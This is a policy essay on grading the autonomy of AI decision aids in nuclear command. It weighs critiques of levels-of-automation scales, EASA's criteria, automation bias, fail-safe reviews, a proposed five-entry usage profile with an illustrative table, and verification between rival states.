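A Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Pentagon on drones and other unmanned systems, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department abandon levels of autonomy, calling them "counter-productive". It thought the armed forces were using too little autonomy, and it complained that levels fed commanders' fears of machines without limits.

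The task force mainly argued that levels draw attention to the computer, although results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. Developers who try to build the functions of a particular level tend to produce brittle systems, which then need extra people to handle what the systems cannot. The task force also denied that a system stays at one level. For example, a drone might follow a route by itself while a person approves each use of its sensors. It would then be at two levels at once, and those levels could change during the flight. Sheridan had meant the levels as a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment, but the armed services had turned them into a roadmap for developers.

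The task force wanted designers to examine a system from three angles instead: its users, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander; the phases of the mission; and the trade-offs that extra autonomy creates. One trade-off is between carrying out a plan efficiently and noticing that the plan no longer fits. For a nuclear planning aid, the users examined would include the president, whom EASA's level leaves out because the end user is a planner.

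Kaber, who had helped develop such scales, published a critique of them in 2018. He objected that they set out who performs each function but not how people respond, as he recalls in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019). He wanted to keep the levels but add each one's likely effects on performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.

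In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail would not fix a faulty concept. They re-examined the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues had pooled and found that only four had used anyone other than students. Of those four, one found better routine performance with more automation, one found worse, and two found no clear difference. Three of the four also measured awareness of the situation, and none found the expected loss. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator became more aware of the situation as automation increased.

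This weakens the best experimental support for EASA's scale. Trained operators in a control room are much more like the crew of a warning centre than students at a laboratory screen are. But five experiments are not many, and a study may find "no clear difference" only because it was too small to detect one.

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe people who tried levels at work and gave them up. Several airlines had policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy. They dropped the rigid definitions after finding that pilots could switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations with no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

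### What the defenders kept

The published defences are modest. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of Kaber's concerns. According to Kaber, Wickens accepts that people's responses do not change smoothly from one level to the next, and that the model has to explain the jumps.

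Endsley's oversight model keeps the level as one design choice among several, and also covers the interface, the operator's trust and attention, and how actively the operator takes part. She describes an "automation conundrum" in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. A level can record how much automation a system has, but not how reliable it is. Two warning aids could both be 1A, and the officers using the more reliable one might be worse at catching its errors.

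The two sides are closer than they seem, because neither claims that the level alone is enough to describe how people and machines will perform together.

### Which objections apply to EASA

The objection about prediction mostly doesn't apply to EASA, because it uses the level to decide which objectives an applicant must meet. Similarly, a building code can set different rules for houses and hospitals without predicting which will catch fire. Cummings, one of the critics in Kaber's summary, saw no use for levels in design except to classify systems, which is how EASA uses them.

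But when EASA exempts level 1A systems from special explanations, it is predicting that they will not change how people work. If a system's level is a poor guide to how trained crews behave, that exemption has a weak basis, and an assessor of a nuclear aid should ask for evidence before granting it.

The task force's point about several levels at once applies only partly to EASA's scheme, because the highest-level rule already allows for systems with mixed functions. EASA also grades a system's full capability, which addresses an objection from Naikar, another critic in Kaber's summary, that levels record only who does what at present. However, the single grade doesn't show which function determined it. One aid might be 2A because it forwards alerts to other command posts, and another because it rearranges an officer's display. EASA could easily fix this by publishing the level of each function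 beside the overall grade.

The objection that levels can be read as a roadmap applies more directly to EASA's levels, because EASA derived them from manufacturers' forecasts of what they would build next. That may do little harm in aviation, but in nuclear command a numbered sequence could make automatic forwarding look like the natural next step after a recommendation. A nuclear authority could guard against this by setting a maximum level for each task before anyone proposes an aid for it.

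The task force's main complaint, that levels focus on the computer, is justified when someone quotes an EASA level alone, because a minister can't tell from "Level 1A" whether the officer has a working radar. The complaint does not hold for EASA's method as a whole, which starts with the end users and has a block of objectives on human factors.

### Grading by how people use the output

Another way to grade AI outputs is by their conditions of use, which requires no knowledge of the software. Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop were more worried about outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can validate than about outputs that people can validate and use without time pressure.

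This distinction doesn't settle the mixed cases, which are common with nuclear aids. An officer may have two minutes and a radar to check against, or two hours and no other source. The workshop's relaxed view of early warning doesn't fit the distinction either, because an alert about a missile that radar cannot yet see is both urgent and hard to validate.

EASA's 2026 principle on verified tools is stricter than the workshop's test in one respect, because being able to check is not enough. If officers could call the radar operators but rarely do, the aid might pass the workshop's test but would fail EASA's. However, EASA's principle includes no condition about time. A nuclear authority would do well to combine the two by asking whether officers actually complete an independent check in the time they have.

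The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes three kinds of test. Evaluators would measure how often a model generates false content when given data like those it would handle in service. They would watch operators use the model in realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the model to see how it and its operators respond. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would run the assessments.

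The second test comes close to measuring how much authority an aid has in practice, so the memo is the most useful of these proposals for addressing automation bias. But the memo does not set a pass mark, so evaluators could learn that tired officers accept a third of false alerts and still have no rule for deciding whether to deploy the aid.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a ceiling on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. The ceiling would cover the whole chain, so a state could not hide a weak link by giving each aid a low grade. But it would be hard to show that a system meets the ceiling. If the ceiling were one chance in a million per year, a state would need about three million years without an accident to demonstrate it from experience with 95 per cent confidence. The state would instead have to estimate the probability from the system's parts, including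 its software. Civil aviation sets numerical limits for equipment failures but relies on assurance levels for software, because engineers have no accepted way to calculate the probability of a design error.

### Reviewing the whole system

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The article argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

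A review of this kind can find aids that nobody submitted for grading. The chatbot behind the report on the Chinese ship was not a nuclear system, so a scheme that relied on developers to apply would have missed it. Reviewers who traced where commanders get their information might have found it. They could also notice that three separately approved aids share one source of data. But a review covers a model only as it is at the time, and the model may be updated many times before the next review.

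Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. This is right, because an inspector or an exercise can test a safeguard but not a principle such as "a human remains in control". For example, a centre could check its logs for breaches of a rule that no officer may confirm an attack without evidence from a second kind of sensor.

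*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, collects a wider range of options. States could set risk tiers for their own systems, modelled on the EU's AI Act, and require shutdown mechanisms. They could ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They could also agree on how to behave in dangerous encounters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for incidents at sea in 1972.

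Su and colleagues also suggest that nuclear states identify which attributes of AI they find destabilising. This would cover aids that threaten stability because they work well, which the other approaches miss. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines. Even at level 1A, with analysts checking every result, an accurate aid of this kind could make China fear for its ability to retaliate.

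### A profile to accompany the level

An assessor could keep EASA's level and add five entries that describe the conditions of use. The profile below draws on these ideas but is new, and neither EASA nor any nuclear authority has proposed or adopted it.

- **Criticality** is the worst credible result of a failure, before counting on anyone to catch it.
- **Time to decide** is the shortest time the end user would have between seeing the output and having to act.
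- **Independent evidence** covers sources that reach the end user without passing through the aid or anything it shares with other aids.
- **Reversibility** describes what people can still undo after acting on the output.
- **Authority in use** is the retention rate from exercises, or the nearest available measure.

The entries depend on each other. Evidence counts only if the end user can consult it in the time available, so if a call to the radar operators takes three minutes and the officer has two, the entry for evidence is "none". Exercises should use the same deadline and evidence as the rest of the profile.

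The table applies the profile to three aids during an intercontinental missile attack. The levels were inferred earlier from EASA's criteria, and all times and percentages are invented.

| | Warning aid that flags a track | Assessment aid that recommends a judgement | Planning aid that cuts 20 options to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI level | 1A | 1B | 1B |
| Criticality | Highest | Highest | Highest |
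| Time to decide | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Independent evidence | None until radar detects the missile | Radar data, processed by separate software | The full list of options, but nothing that can confirm the ranking |
| Reversibility | Good: officers can call off a conference | Partial: commanders can recall aircraft but not missiles | None once missiles have left |
| Authority in use | 55 per cent of correct judgements kept | 85 per cent kept | Planners' own first choice stays on the shortlist in 50 per cent of trials, against 80 per cent without the aid |

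The warning aid has the lowest level and the worst figures for evidence and authority in use. It is tolerable as long as a flagged track can start only steps that people can undo. If commanders let the same flag trigger an irreversible step, the aid would become the most dangerous of the three, even though its software and level had not changed.

The assessment aid looks best only while the radar works. Without radar, the evidence entry becomes "none" and the 85 per cent figure no longer applies, because officers achieved it using radar data. The centre would need a second profile for that condition and a procedure for when officers should switch to it.

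The planning aid needs a different measure, because a retention rate can only be calculated when there is a correct answer, and a ranking of war plans has none. Comparing planners with and without the aid shows how much it changes their choices, but not whether it improves them. A gap of 30 percentage points is therefore a reason to examine the aid's priorities, not proof of a fault.

Combining the entries into one score would be a mistake, because ten minutes of thinking time could offset an irreversible result, and a high mark for a reliable radar could obscure the fact that officers never consult it.

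The developer can supply the level, but the command that runs the warning centre would have to complete most of the profile, because it sets the deadlines and holds the exercises. It would then have an interest in reporting flattering figures. Independent fail-safe reviewers could check the entries against logs and repeat some of the exercises.

A serious objection to the profile is that it would take more time and money, since its five entries offer more to debate than one level does. The Defense Science Board complained that the services had wasted both debating definitions of autonomy. A regulator can also write "level 2A" into a rule more easily than a page of conditions. The profile is probably worth the effort only for aids of the highest criticality. For software that schedules maintenance, the authority level and the assurance level are enough.

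### Using grades between rival states

American and Russian inspectors used to count missiles under New START, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states might still cooperate more readily on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear issues or other uses of AI.

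Inspection would be much harder for software than for missiles. Lin (2025) lists the difficulty of verifying agreements on AI among five principles for its use in the nuclear field. Satellite images can show a silo, but they cannot show whether an officer must approve an alert. A state that let inspectors read the code would show them how to attack it, and it could install a different version after they left. The reliability of the declared grade would therefore depend on the state's motives, and a government that makes automated threats has reason to exaggerate the grade.

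Outsiders can see evidence of some of the profile's entries. Large warning radars are hard to hide, so a rival can tell whether a second kind of sensor exists, though not whether its data run through the same software. Submarines at sea suggest that a leader could risk waiting for confirmation. Outsiders cannot observe a retention rate, and a state would be foolish to publish a low one, because an enemy would learn how easily a false signal might fool the state's officers.

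States also disagree about whether to discuss degrees of human control. In talks on autonomous weapons, according to Su and colleagues, Russia has called any discussion of the "forms and degrees of human involvement" inappropriate, and a grading scheme is such a discussion. But Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons worry instead that endorsing human control could make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate. A published grade might strengthen that impression by looking like a safety certificate.

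Grades could still be useful as a shared vocabulary. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that nuclear powers begin with shared terminology and confidence-building measures before attempting more ambitious agreements. Officials from two rivals could each grade the same set of imaginary aids, such as the one whose confidence figure obliges an officer to call a conference. If only one side counted that arrangement as human control, they would have found a disagreement without revealing anything about their own systems.

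States could also adopt limits without waiting for verification. Lin recommends that they manage the risks through self-imposed restrictions. States have more incentive to keep these limits than limits on missile numbers. Secretly building extra missiles gives a state an advantage over its rival, but secretly letting a classifier confirm attacks increases its own chance of starting a war by mistake, though it may save a few minutes. This argument is weaker for a state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike, because those few minutes may be what it wants most.

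A formal agreement would work better if it covered conduct that the other side can observe. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points out that governments already have crisis hotlines, missile launch notifications and advance notice of major exercises. They could also promise that, when only one kind of sensor supports a warning, they will use the hotline before taking visible steps such as sending bombers into the air. The rival could see that bombers had taken off without a call, even if it didn't know the aid's level.
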